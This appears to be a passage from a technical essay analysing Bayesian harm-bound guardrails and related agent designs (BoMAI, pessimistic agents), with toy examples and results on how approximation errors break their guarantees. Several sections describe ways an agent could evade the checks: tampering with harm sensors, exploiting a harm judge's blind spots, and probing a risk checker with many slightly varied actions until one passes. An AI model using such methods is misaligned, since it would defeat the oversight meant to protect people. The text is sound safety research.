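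Realizability, the assumption that the prior gives some weight to the true theory, also matters. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior that puts all its weight on two false theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the theories give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine and each tail divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, a lead of three heads gives odds of 729 to 1. Because the coin is fair, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, and the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

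### The weak bound and the strong bound

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees. The true theory may then never dominate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues instead derive two bounds from the floor in the background section: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

For the weak bound, the guardrail takes the largest product of weight and harm probability and divides it by the floor:

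true probability of harm ≤ largest (weight × harm probability) ÷ (δ × prior of the true theory)

The bound follows because the true theory's product is at most the largest product and its weight is at least the floor. Dividing the largest product by the floor therefore gives a value no smaller than the true theory's harm probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action and at every time.

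Dividing by the floor can make the bound too high to be useful. If the true theory has a prior of 0.05 and δ is 0.1, the floor is 0.005, and dividing by it multiplies every product by 200. Theory C's product of 0.0090 becomes 1.8, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability. Even without theory C, the bound would exceed the plant's limit of 0.05. Theory A predicts a harm probability of only one in a thousand, but its product of 0.0009 becomes 0.18.

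The strong bound avoids the division by using the consensus imitator's plausible set. The set includes a theory only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the theories ranked above it. If α is 1, the set contains only the top theory, and any smaller α still gives a finite set.

Then, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ at all times and for all actions:

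true probability of harm ≤ highest harm probability in the plausible set

The floor keeps the true theory in the set, so the maximum includes its estimate.

With a prior of 0.05 and δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.005. At α = 0.004, theory C qualifies with its weight of 0.01, and the bound is 0.90. At α = 0.02, theory C would need a weight of 0.02, so it drops out and theory B's estimate of 0.02 becomes the highest.

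| Rule | Estimated probability of harm if the valve opens | When it is an upper bound on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three theories | 0.0117 | No guarantee |
| Theory with the largest product | 0.90 | Independent data and distinct theories, after an unknown wait |
| Weak bound, δ = 0.1 | 1.8 | With probability at least 0.9 |
| Strong bound, α = 0.004 | 0.90 | With probability at least 0.92 |
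| Strong bound, α = 0.02 | 0.02 | With probability at least 0.6 |

The probabilities in the last two rows are α divided by the prior of 0.05, which is an upper bound on the chance that the true theory ever leaves the set. With α = 0.02, the guardrail opens the valve, but the designer has accepted up to a 40% chance that the true theory leaves the set at some point. If theory C is true, it has already left.

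### A true theory of 1,000 bits

The prior of 0.05 is generous, since it is what the truth would get as one of twenty equally likely candidates. Bengio suggested weighting hypotheses by length, as the universal prior does. A true theory of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of ordinary text, then has a prior of about 10^−301, and with δ = 0.1, α has to be below about 10^−302. A realistic account of the world would be far longer than 125 characters.

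At such an α, the plausible set would contain a huge number of theories. Even if the true theory has gained nearly all the posterior weight, the set still includes false copies of it, like those in the 2020 theorem, that predict disaster if the valve opens. A copy stays in the set as long as its extra prediction takes fewer than about 1,000 bits to describe, so almost any disaster that a programmer could describe in 125 characters would be enough to block the action.

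Bengio answers part of this by arguing that theories people have already written down can have short descriptions. An AI that has read the scientific literature can specify a theory by its place in an encyclopaedia instead of spelling it out. In an encyclopaedia of ten million entries, specifying a place takes about 24 bits, which corresponds to a prior of around one in 17 million, far higher than 10^−301. But no single entry predicts everything an agent will observe, and a theory that combines 40 entries again needs nearly 1,000 bits, plus more to describe how they fit together.

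A better option is to apply the theorem later, since it holds from any starting point, with the posterior at that moment as the new prior. If a long period of harmless data has raised the true theory's weight to 0.05, an α just below 0.005 is enough from then on. This helps more here than it did for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, whose plausible set must include the false copies, however small their weights are. The harm bound only requires the true theory to be in the set, because every theory comes with its own estimate of harm. But somebody has to supply information about harm, and the designer would still be guessing, because nobody can check that the true theory's weight has reached 0.05.

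### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a problem small enough to compute the posterior exactly. The problem was a bandit with ten arms, which are options that each give a random reward. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and the actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

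Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior probability. The agent updates its posterior after each reward and chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set this threshold at an estimate of the best arm's average reward across random bandits. The arms with the highest expected rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety.

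An episode lasts at most 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a limit C, and if no arm is left, the episode ends. The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes:

- The product guardrail uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, even though the data here are not independent.
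- The plausible-set guardrail uses the highest harm probability in the plausible set, for various values of α.
- The averaging guardrail uses the mixture's probability of harm.
- The cheating guardrail knows the true theory. No real system could use it, but it shows how much of the danger comes from ignorance.

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at C = 0.1. An agent that ran a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would explode in about 93% of episodes. All the bounds share this limitation. A single δ covers every decision, but the bounds limit only the risk of each action, and those risks add up. At C = 0.01, an agent could still explode in 22% of episodes. Keeping the total below 1% would require a C of about 0.0004.

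The averaging guardrail had no explosions at small values of C, but at larger values it had frequent explosions and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

The plausible-set guardrail's results depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. Raising α increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the explosions eventually came so early that reward fell again. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed roughly like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product guardrail was about as conservative as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

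Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90% guarantee requires α below about 0.0001. With α that low, all 1,024 theories are in the plausible set at the first step. The following figures for that step are calculated from the set-up. The explosion threshold is about 4.1. For every arm, the theory that predicts the most danger is the one in which all ten features yield reward, and under that theory any arm with three or more features has over a 10% chance of exploding. At C = 0.1 the guardrail therefore accepts only arms with two features or fewer. More than half of all bandits have no such arm, so more than half of all episodes end before the agent acts. At C = 0.01 about nine in ten do. The averaging guardrail at C = 0.1 accepts any arm with up to four features, and about 99% of bandits have one.

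This is a serious problem for a system that learns by acting. The agent knows least during its early steps, so the plausible set is largest and the guardrail strictest then. If the guardrail blocks all of those steps, the agent never collects the evidence that would shrink the set.

### How often the bound held

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the strong bound was correct. They ran an agent that picked arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no explosions, and compared the plausible set's highest estimate with the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees that the estimate is at least as high as the true probability with a frequency of at least 1 − α/prior. That is about 90% when α is 0.0001, but the theorem guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees.

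The overall frequency is misleading. It was high because of the less dangerous arms, where an overestimate is easy and matters less. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate, so a guardrail that is right about most actions can still underestimate the harm of most dangerous ones.

### The average or the worst case?

Taken at face value, the experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst case. The averaging guardrail needs no α, and no setting of α was clearly better than it. But the test was unusually favorable to averaging, because the experimenters drew each hidden list at random with equal probabilities and the agent's prior gave every list equal weight. When the prior matches the process that generates the truth, the mixture's estimates are correct on average, so that, for example, about 5% of actions with an estimated risk of 5% cause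 harm. Outside the experiment, there is a single truth that isn't drawn from the designer's prior. If that prior gives too little weight to the dangerous theories, the average will consistently underestimate the risk.

The comparison also depends on the explosion threshold. In the first version of the paper, Bengio and colleagues set it at the true average reward of the best arm in each bandit, so the best arm always had a harm probability of 0.5. They reported that at larger values of C, the averaging guardrail had only slightly more explosions than the cheating one and somewhat lower reward. The averaging guardrail looks worse with the threshold used in the published version.

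Averaging also provides a guarantee. The average is at least the true theory's weight times the true probability of harm, so dividing the average by the floor on that weight gives an upper bound on the true probability. With a floor of 0.005, an average below 0.00025 would ensure, with probability at least 0.9, that the true probability of harm is below 0.05. The plant's average for opening the valve is 0.0117, nearly 50 times that threshold. This guarantee is even weaker than the weak bound, since the average is always at least as large as the largest single product. But it needs only one number, which a trained network can output directly, and the later safety case for a single predictor starts from such a number.

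Bengio and colleagues favour the plausible set over the largest product as a practical safeguard, because the set gives a much stronger conclusion. They concede that the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone. Theories sampled from the posterior give a fair estimate of the average, but the sample will probably miss a theory with a weight of one in a million. At a low α, that theory can determine the bound on harm. They list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

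### Harm that nobody records

All these bounds concern harm as the true theory defines it, but the system learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that make the same predictions as long as the recording works. In one, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, it is 1 when somebody or something has recorded harm.

Suppose a sensor at the plant logs every leak while it is working. Data collected during that time can't distinguish the two theories, just as the data couldn't distinguish BoMAI's typed-reward and stored-reward models. The theories make different predictions about a plan to unplug the sensor and then open the valve. Under the recorded-harm theory, this plan is perfectly safe because the log will stay empty.

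The problem gets worse once the sensor has failed. If a leak occurs and the log stays empty, the log matches what the recorded-harm theory predicts. If that theory gave the empty log a probability of 0.99 and the actual-harm theory gave it 0.01, the odds of the actual-harm theory relative to the recorded-harm theory fall by a factor of 99. This makes the guardrail less sensitive to later leaks that the sensor misses.

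BoMAI's prior was meant to favour the right model. Bengio and colleagues instead rely on the plausible set, which can contain both theories. The probability that both stay in the set until the recording first fails approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If the actual-harm theory counts tampering with the records as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

The answer is partial, as the paper's wording about the AI system ("could attempt to avoid") suggests. It covers only the first failure. After that, the actual-harm theory may fall out of the set, leaving the guardrail unprotected against further tampering of the same kind. An ordinary sensor fault could also damage the posterior in the same way as a deliberate attack. The definition of harm has to include tampering, so somebody must have given the system reason to believe that an unplugged sensor is bad in itself. The result also needs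 a low α, which brings back the false alarms.

A related weakness appears when a separate program judges whether a situation is harmful, such as a language model using what it has learned about people's values. The judge might be unreliable in unusual situations, and Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent could then steer towards the rare situations where the judge misses the harm. The guardrail would catch this only if some theory in the plausible set predicted the judge's error and still counted the outcome as harmful.

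### Too much caution, and a mentor to reduce it

The theorems limit how far the guardrail can underestimate harm, but not how far it can overestimate it. A guardrail that always reported a probability of 1 would satisfy every bound in the paper. Bengio and colleagues list overestimation first among their open problems, and note that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions however large the dataset is.

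Refusing to act also isn't always safe. When an episode of the bandit ends early, the agent loses only the reward it would have earned, but in a plant where pressure is building up, keeping the valve shut may be dangerous. A designer can treat "do nothing" as an action for the guardrail to check, but then a low α may make the guardrail reject every option, and the theorem doesn't specify what to do next.

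As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. In the three-theory example, one harmless opening by the engineer is enough, as it was for the pessimistic agent. At α = 0.004, that opening removes theory C from the plausible set and lowers the bound from 0.90 to 0.02.

A mentor helps much less when α is tiny. At α = 10^−302, theory C would survive about 300 harmless openings, since each one reduces its weight only tenfold. A theory that the valve is safe until opening number 5,000 and then explodes is harder to remove, because the first 4,999 demonstrations don't count against it. Specifying the fatal opening takes few bits, so for a true theory of 1,000 bits the plausible set would include versions of this theory for numbers beyond 10^250. However many openings the engineer demonstrates, some theory in the set predicts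 that the next one will be fatal. With α = 0.004, only the simplest of these theories could enter the set, and demonstrations would soon rule them out.

So the mentor solves the problem only if the designer can justify a moderate α, which requires either a small class of theories or good reason to believe that the true theory already has a lot of weight. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does as well as its mentor, but Bengio and colleagues, who propose the mentor as a plausible approach, don't prove a corresponding result for the guardrail.

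Bengio also wants the system to express its hypotheses in a form that people can read, which could make caution less restrictive. A full theory of the world would be too large to read or compute with, so Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the scenarios people imagine going wrong before a risky decision. In the plant, such an explanation could be as short as "the seal may have cracked". An engineer who read it could inspect the seal to distinguish theory B from theory C without opening the valve.

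## What errors in the posterior do to the guarantees

Every proof so far assumes that the system computes its posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect to use a trained network instead, and they leave open how to correct for its errors. A designer can compensate for some kinds of error by lowering the cut-off for the plausible set, but other kinds remove the guarantee. The derivations below are new unless a source is cited. They use only the published proofs and some arithmetic, but no reviewer has checked them.

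### Losing part of the truth's weight

The strong harm bound needs the true theory to stay in the plausible set. With an exact posterior it does so with probability at least 1 − δ, provided α is less than δ times the truth's prior. Now suppose an approximation produces weights that sum to 1 and never gives the true theory less than 1/c of its exact weight. With the same probability, the approximate weight of the truth never falls below

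δ × prior of the true theory ÷ c.

The set includes every theory with an approximate weight of at least α, so dividing α by c restores the bound. With a prior of 0.05 and δ = 0.1, α had to be below 0.005. If c is 10, α has to be below 0.0005.

Mistakes about the rivals' weights don't affect this argument as long as the weights still add up to 1. Some methods produce only relative scores, and if those added up to 3, the designer would have to divide α by another factor of 3. If the network can also underestimate a theory's harm probability by up to 0.01, the designer has to correct for that separately by adding 0.01 to the bound.

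The correction makes the guardrail stricter, since up to 2,000 theories can have a weight of 0.0005, compared with 200 at 0.005. It affects the consensus imitator more, because the limit on its queries grows with 1/α³. In the three-action example, c = 10 raises that limit from about 12 billion to 12 trillion. Even the higher limit depends on wrong models losing weight as they should. If the approximation keeps overstating a wrong model's weight, that model stays in the plausible set and the imitator may never query less often.

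Nobody can measure c for a trained network without the exact posterior. c may also grow as observations accumulate, and a small consistent bias is much more dangerous than small random errors. Suppose a method updates its weights after each observation, and each update understates the truth's weight by a further factor of 1.01. After 1,000 observations, it has understated that weight by a factor of about 21,000, and any fixed α eventually fails. If the 1% errors are instead independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel, and the typical factor after 1,000 observations is only about 1.4.

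### Why a small total error is not enough

A common measure of an approximation is its total error, the largest error it makes in the probability of any set of theories. The total error can be small even when the approximation gives the true theory zero weight.

After the gauge shows zero, the plant's exact weights are 0.90 for theory A (empty pipe), 0.09 for theory B (sound seal) and 0.01 for theory C (cracked seal). An approximation with weights of 0.91, 0.09 and 0 has a total error of only 0.01, but dropping theory C reduces the highest harm estimate from 0.90 to 0.02. Lowering α can't restore theory C, because its weight is 0.

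A total error is harmless if it is smaller than the floor, the lower bound on the weight the exact posterior gives the truth. If the floor is 0.005 and the total error is at most 0.001, the approximation still gives the truth a weight of at least 0.004. But for a true theory of 1,000 bits the floor is around 10^−302, and an approximation that accurate is hard to imagine.

Averages are more robust, because the mixture's harm probability can change by no more than the total error. In this example it falls from 0.0117 to 0.0027, a change of less than 0.01 that still makes the action look four times safer. A designer who relies on the average can allow for the error by lowering the limit. If the network's average can be 0.0001 too low, the limit of 0.00025 that goes with a floor of 0.005 becomes 0.00015. The network then has to be accurate to the fourth decimal place on every action it checks.

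The Kullback–Leibler divergence can also be small despite the problem. If the approximation deletes theory C, its divergence from the posterior is only about 0.01 nats. The reverse divergence, of the posterior from the approximation, is infinite, which is a much better warning. But if the approximation instead cuts theory C's weight by a factor of 1,000, the reverse divergence is only about 0.06 nats. The guarantee depends on the weight of one particular theory, and the designer doesn't know which one it is.

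### A false hypothesis that has to survive

Cohen and Hutter's proof for the pessimistic agent relies on a false model that matches the true world except that reward drops to zero after an unprecedented event E. The approximate posterior must therefore preserve this model's weight. If it gives the model at least 1/c of its weight under the exact posterior, dividing 1 − β by c restores the theorem. With c = 10, for example, a β of 0.999 becomes 0.9999.

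However, an approximation can be accurate without keeping the copy of the true model that predicts zero reward after an unprecedented event E. An approximation that put all its weight on the true world would predict perfectly, and it would make the harm bound exact. But the pessimistic agent would lose its protection against unprecedented events, because no model in its set would predict zero reward after E. The agent could still avoid E if the true model predicted a low reward, but the theorem was meant to avoid relying on that.

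A developer also cannot use prediction tests to find out whether a network has dropped the copy, because until E happens, a network without the copy performs exactly as well as one that has kept it.

### Theories that a sample misses

Suppose the approximate posterior matches the true one exactly, but the system can only draw theories from it at random. Ten independent draws miss a theory with posterior weight 0.01 about 90% of the time, and 300 draws miss it about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including a theory, a guardrail needs about three draws divided by the theory's weight, which is 600 draws for a weight of 0.005 and three million for a weight of one in a million.

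Repeated decisions add to the risk. The exact theorem covers every decision with a single δ, but a guardrail that draws 300 new theories each time will almost certainly miss theory C at least once in 100 decisions. Fixing this takes fairly few extra draws, because the number needed per decision grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. Just under 1,000 draws per decision keep the chance of any miss in 1,000 decisions below 5%. A low weight on theory C is harder to make up for, since the number of draws needed grows in proportion to 1/weight.

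Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to sample cautious theories directly. If the network draws theories in proportion to weight times harm probability, it picks theory C in 77% of draws, and the chance that ten draws all miss it is less than one in two million. But if theory C's weight were one in a million, it would come up in only about 0.03% of draws. The plausible set can contain theories with weights this small when α is low, so this sampling suits the largest-product rule better than the strong bound.

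Sampling also affects the decision to ask for help. If BoMAI estimates its expected information gain from ten sampled models and all ten agree, the estimate is zero, so it doesn't call its mentor. The pessimistic agent deliberately draws just one world model and one mentor policy for this decision, and its proof accounts for the randomness. But the proof doesn't cover a sampler that has stopped drawing the true world model or the mentor's true policy. The agent might then never discover that the mentor does better.

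### Searches that stop early

A guardrail could search for the most cautious plausible theory instead of relying on a sample to include it. If the search misses some plausible theories, the highest harm estimate it finds can't exceed the highest in the whole set, so any resulting error makes the action look safer than it would under a complete search.

The other designs that use a plausible set err in the same direction. Omitting a model from the set can only raise the pessimistic agent's estimate of a plan's value and the imitator's probability of taking a dangerous action.

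Some omissions don't weaken the guarantee. If the search misses some of the theories ranked above a given theory, that theory qualifies for the plausible set more easily, which errs towards caution. The search also doesn't have to find the true theory, as long as it finds a plausible theory that predicts at least as much harm from the action as the true one.

To be sure that it has found one, though, the guardrail has to prove that none of the theories it did not examine combines enough weight with a higher estimate of harm. This is easy for the exploding bandit, which has only 1,024 theories, but for a large neural network the proof would have to cover an astronomical number of parameter settings.

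BoMAI's safety theorem requires an even more accurate search. In the earlier example, its prior made the typed-reward model 1,024 times as probable as the stored-reward model, and the data never changed that ratio. A search that accepts any model within a factor of 1,100 of the best could return either. A factor of 1,024 is a difference in training loss of about 6.9 nats over the whole dataset. With a million observations, that is 0.000007 nats per observation, so an optimiser that stopped slightly short of the minimum could easily return the wrong model.

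### An agent that looks for the checker's mistakes

With an exact posterior, the strong bound covers all the actions an agent proposes at once, however many there are. An approximate checker makes different mistakes about different actions, so an agent can look for an action where the mistake is in its favour.

If a checker passes one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. To keep that chance below 1%, the checker would have to pass no more than about one in 100,000.

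This can happen even if the checker overestimates risk as often as it underestimates it. Suppose its error in the logarithm of the odds of harm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has 1,000 actions that each cause harm half the time. The largest underestimate among them is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, which makes the estimated odds about 1/25 of the true odds. The checker then puts that action's risk at just under 4%, so the action passes the plant's 5% limit.

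Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. A network's mistakes about similar actions are probably similar, so a thousand variations on one plan may give the agent far fewer than a thousand separate chances to find a mistake. But an agent that learns from each refusal can do better than guessing, and once it finds a mistake, it can exploit it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues themselves ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and they note that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

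If a designer limits the agent to ten proposals instead of 1,000, the chance in the first example falls to about 1%. The limit is less useful if developers trained the agent against the same checker, because the agent may already have made thousands of attempts during training. If the checker also draws new theories each time and misses the decisive one 5% of the time, an agent that submits the same action 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting it approved. Storing the first verdict prevents exact repeats, but the agent can still change an unimportant detail and resubmit.

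### When no hypothesis is true

So far the truth has been in the class. If it is missing, even an exact posterior offers no floor under its weight.

Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent, the posterior still converges on the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which are those that predict the observations best on average. If several theories are equally close, their combined weight tends to 1, but the posterior may keep shifting weight among them, as in the example of a fair coin and two theories on which it is biased.

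This convergence makes predictions of the observations as good as the class allows, but it doesn't preserve the bound on harm. Suppose all three theories about the pipe are wrong. A loose blockage makes the pressure come and go, the gauge shows pressure on 40% of readings, and opening the valve causes harm with probability 0.5. Theory A predicts pressure on 10% of readings, while theories B and C predict it on 90%, so A is the closest to the true rate.

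In fifty typical readings, 20 show pressure and 30 show zero. These readings multiply the odds of A over each of the others by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. The mixture and the most probable theory both give a risk of about 0.001, and so does the plausible set unless α is below about 3 × 10^−11. This estimate is wrong, and more readings increase the posterior probability of the theory that produces it.

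A simple statistical check would reveal the problem here. Under theory A, the chance of seeing pressure on 20 or more of 50 readings is about one in 40 million. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem because it only compares the theories with one another. But the check only tests predictions about the gauge, and a theory can pass it while being wrong about what happens when the valve opens.

### A world that contains the agent

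Using a very large class may not avoid the problem. No computer can run the universal class, and any class that a computer can run leaves out worlds that need too much computation, possibly including the agent's own.

The pessimistic agent has to run many of the models in its class, so its computation can exceed the time and memory limit on each model. If the agent's observations depend on that computation, an exact model of its world would have to reproduce the computation, which would put the model over the limit and outside the class. The observations could depend on the computation if a person reads the agent's internal logs and reacts to them, or if another program predicts what the agent will do.

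The designs avoid part of this difficulty. The world models of Cohen and colleagues and of Cohen and Hutter take the agent's actions as inputs, so they don't have to predict what the agent will choose. In the bandit experiment, each theory predicts both the agent's actions and the rewards. But the agent's policy depends only on the history so far, so every theory gives the next action the same probability, and that probability cancels in Bayes' rule. Neither approach helps if the computation affects the world other than through the chosen actions.

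### Is there anything between a true class and no guarantee?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the harm bound, objects mainly to the realizability assumption. To confirm that assumption, a developer would have to confirm that the system's world model is adequate wherever harm is at stake, which is close to the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The post accepts the theorems and acknowledges that the paper states its assumptions openly, but claims there is "no graceful degradation" if the truth is missing.

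The point about checking is largely right. The blockage example shows that fitting the data better than every rival doesn't make a theory correct about harm. But the claim about degradation is too strong. Suppose the class contains a theory h that is close to the truth, in the sense that no course of events is more than K times as probable under the truth as under h. Then:

- If h generated the data, its weight would ever fall below (δ/K) × its prior with probability at most δ/K. This is the usual floor with a smaller failure probability.
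- In the real world, the same event is at most K times as likely, so its probability is at most δ.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of h therefore never falls below δ × its prior ÷ K.

With K = 10, a prior of 0.05 and δ = 0.1, an α below 0.0005 keeps h in the plausible set, so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the harm probability under h. If that probability is close to the true one, the estimate is nearly an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

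K usually grows with the number of observations. If h can understate the probability of each observation by a factor of 1.01, K reaches 10 after about 230 observations and 21,000 after 1,000. The guarantee degrades gradually, but it may still become worthless over a long run. The designer also has to trust h's estimate of harm, which the observations may never test.

Cohen and colleagues leave approximate realizability out of their imitation paper, but they suggest that if the best available model of the demonstrator rarely causes some bad event, the imitator plausibly rarely will either. The same argument gives this some support over a limited run, because while a close model is in the plausible set, the imitator can't choose an action on its own more often than that model would.

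The post also objects that the proofs need a countable class of theories. This is less of an obstacle on a digital computer, where a network with a million 16-bit parameters has a finite number of settings. But a uniform prior over those settings gives each one a probability of only about 10^−4,800,000. Many settings behave identically, so the total prior probability of the behaviour that matters may be much higher, though nobody knows by how much.

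Another way to deal with the objection is to offer a weaker guarantee. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, state their safety result relative to the posterior instead of the truth. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The result therefore doesn't need the truth to be in the class, but it doesn't rule out an accident like the one with the blocked pipe.

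### Hypotheses that leave some questions open

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, with no weights for how likely each member is to be correct. The philosopher Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set of this kind a credal set. The agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

In the plant, a hypothesis could consist only of the claims that the gauge shows pressure on between 10% and 90% of readings and that opening the valve causes harm with probability at most 0.9. The blocked pipe fits this hypothesis even though nobody thought of blockages. The worst-case probability of harm is 0.9, so the valve stays shut.

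Realizability then requires only that the truth lie inside one of the sets, which is easier to satisfy than having the exact truth in the class. The learner also has an easier target, which in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) is the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. This is the value the learner could guarantee if it knew the right set but not how the world would behave within it.

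*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves bounds on regret, the reward a learner loses relative to such a target, in problems where each hypothesis is a credal set. In one special case the bound grows as D²√N, where D is the problem's dimension and N is the number of steps, which is looser than the D√N bound from an earlier result. The bounds apply to expected regret rather than to regret with high probability, and the paper leaves open when its algorithm can run efficiently. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements this kind of worst-case planning in a finite setting. Its hypotheses are more general than credal sets because each element combines a probability part with a constant offset.

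This is a promising way to weaken realizability, but the designer still has to choose the sets. Widening a set makes it more likely to contain the truth, but may also forbid almost every action. Regret is also a poor measure of safety on its own, since a learner can have low regret over a million steps and still cause a disaster on the first. And if a system approximates the worst case within a set, stopping early makes the action look safer, as it does in the guardrail's search.

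### The error that breaks each design

| Design and guarantee | What its proof needs from the posterior | Error that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| BoMAI: becoming unambitious | The single most probable model in the class, under a prior that penalises memory | A search that accepts a slightly less probable model |
| BoMAI: matching the mentor | Lasting weight on the truth, and the information gain expected over all models | A sample of models that agree, so BoMAI stops calling the mentor too early |
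| Pessimistic agent: respecting precedent | A false copy of the true world in the plausible set | An approximation that drops the copy, however well it predicts |
| Pessimistic agent: matching the mentor | A continuing chance of drawing the true world and the mentor's true policy | A sampler that stops drawing either of them |
| Consensus imitator: not exceeding the demonstrator's probabilities | The true model of the demonstrator in the plausible set | Deleting or overlooking that model, which can raise the lowest probability |
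| Consensus imitator: asking less often | Wrong models that either become accurate or lose weight | Overstating a wrong model's weight indefinitely |
| Guardrail with independent data | A true theory that eventually outweighs every rival | A missing truth, when the closest theory is wrong about harm |
| Guardrail with the weak bound | A known floor under the truth's weight | Understating that weight by more than the designer allowed for |
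| Guardrail with the strong bound | The true theory in the plausible set, and the highest harm estimate in that set | Deleting the truth, drawing too few samples or ending the search early |
| Guardrail that averages and divides by the floor | An accurate average and a known floor | An error in the average as large as the very low limit it has to meet |
| Any guardrail facing an agent that can try many actions | A bound that covers all actions at once | Errors that differ between actions, which the agent can search for |

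## How well trained networks approximate a posterior: methods and measurements up to 2026

Whether the guarantees survive depends on which errors real methods make. Most of these methods come from research on prediction, where an approximation is good if it predicts well on average. The worst-case designs also need the method to keep low-weight hypotheses, such as theory C (the cracked seal), that fit the data so far but make different predictions from their rivals in new situations.

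### Parameters, functions and theories

Researchers use the word "posterior" for several things. A posterior over a network's parameters gives a probability to every possible setting of them. Many settings compute the same function, so a posterior over functions gives each function the total probability of the settings that compute it.

The safety proofs concern a posterior over theories that predict both the observations and the harm. A network that labels photographs of gauges computes a function from pictures to readings, which doesn't predict what happens when a valve opens. A posterior over such functions can be exact and still be useless to a guardrail. The proofs would apply to it only if each network were a complete model of the world and the prior over parameters gave the true model a reasonable weight.

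### Does ordinary training already sample from a posterior?

Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a noisy path because each step uses a small random batch of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a constant step size moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the parameters it visits approximate samples from a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) adds that SGD would match a standard method of posterior sampling if its noise had the right strength, was equally strong in every direction and never changed. But samples from around one optimum leave out any hypothesis that lies elsewhere.

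Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared many separate training runs with a posterior over functions. The networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same function if their labels matched on all 100 test images, which allows about 1.3 × 10^30 functions. A function's posterior probability is how often it would appear among networks with randomly drawn parameters that label every training image correctly. Mingard and colleagues estimated this probability with a Gaussian process that stands in for an infinitely wide network. They drew a million samples from that posterior and trained a real network a million times from random starting points.

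The distribution over functions found by SGD was very similar to the posterior. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the posterior's probability and 97.70% of SGD's.

This is encouraging for functions with a moderate weight, because the functions that SGD missed held only 0.04% of the posterior's probability. In 2.3% of its runs, SGD found functions that were absent from the posterior sample, which errs towards keeping too many hypotheses. However, the result depends on the optimiser. An idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed functions that held 22.5% of the posterior's probability.

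The experiment can't settle the safety question, though. A million samples will usually miss a function whose probability is well below one in a million, and Mingard and colleagues say that fully comparing low-probability functions is not feasible. The 100 test digits also came from the same collection as the training images. Two networks that agree on those digits count as one function even if they disagree about every other kind of image, so the comparison doesn't show how networks behave in new situations.

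### Noisy gradients and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

If each training run is roughly one draw from a posterior, a developer can collect hypotheses by training the same network several times from different random starting points. Researchers call the result a deep ensemble. Reliably including a function with a posterior weight of 0.01 would take about 300 networks, each of which takes as much compute to train as the first.

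A cheaper option is to collect many samples from one long run. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds deliberate noise to each training step. *BayesDLL* (2023) gives the rule:

new parameters = old parameters + (η/2) × gradient of [log prior + (N/n) × log probability of the batch] + √η × random noise

Here η is the step size, N is the number of data points and n is the batch size. The gradient moves the parameters towards values that fit the data, while the noise keeps them from settling. The developer discards the early steps and treats later parameter values as samples from the posterior. Each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary SGD step, but using batches introduces a bias.

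Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids that bias by using the whole dataset at every step. It treats the parameters as the position of a particle and simulates the particle's motion over a surface defined by the posterior. After many small steps, it accepts or rejects the new position using a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. Given unlimited time, its samples come from the exact posterior.

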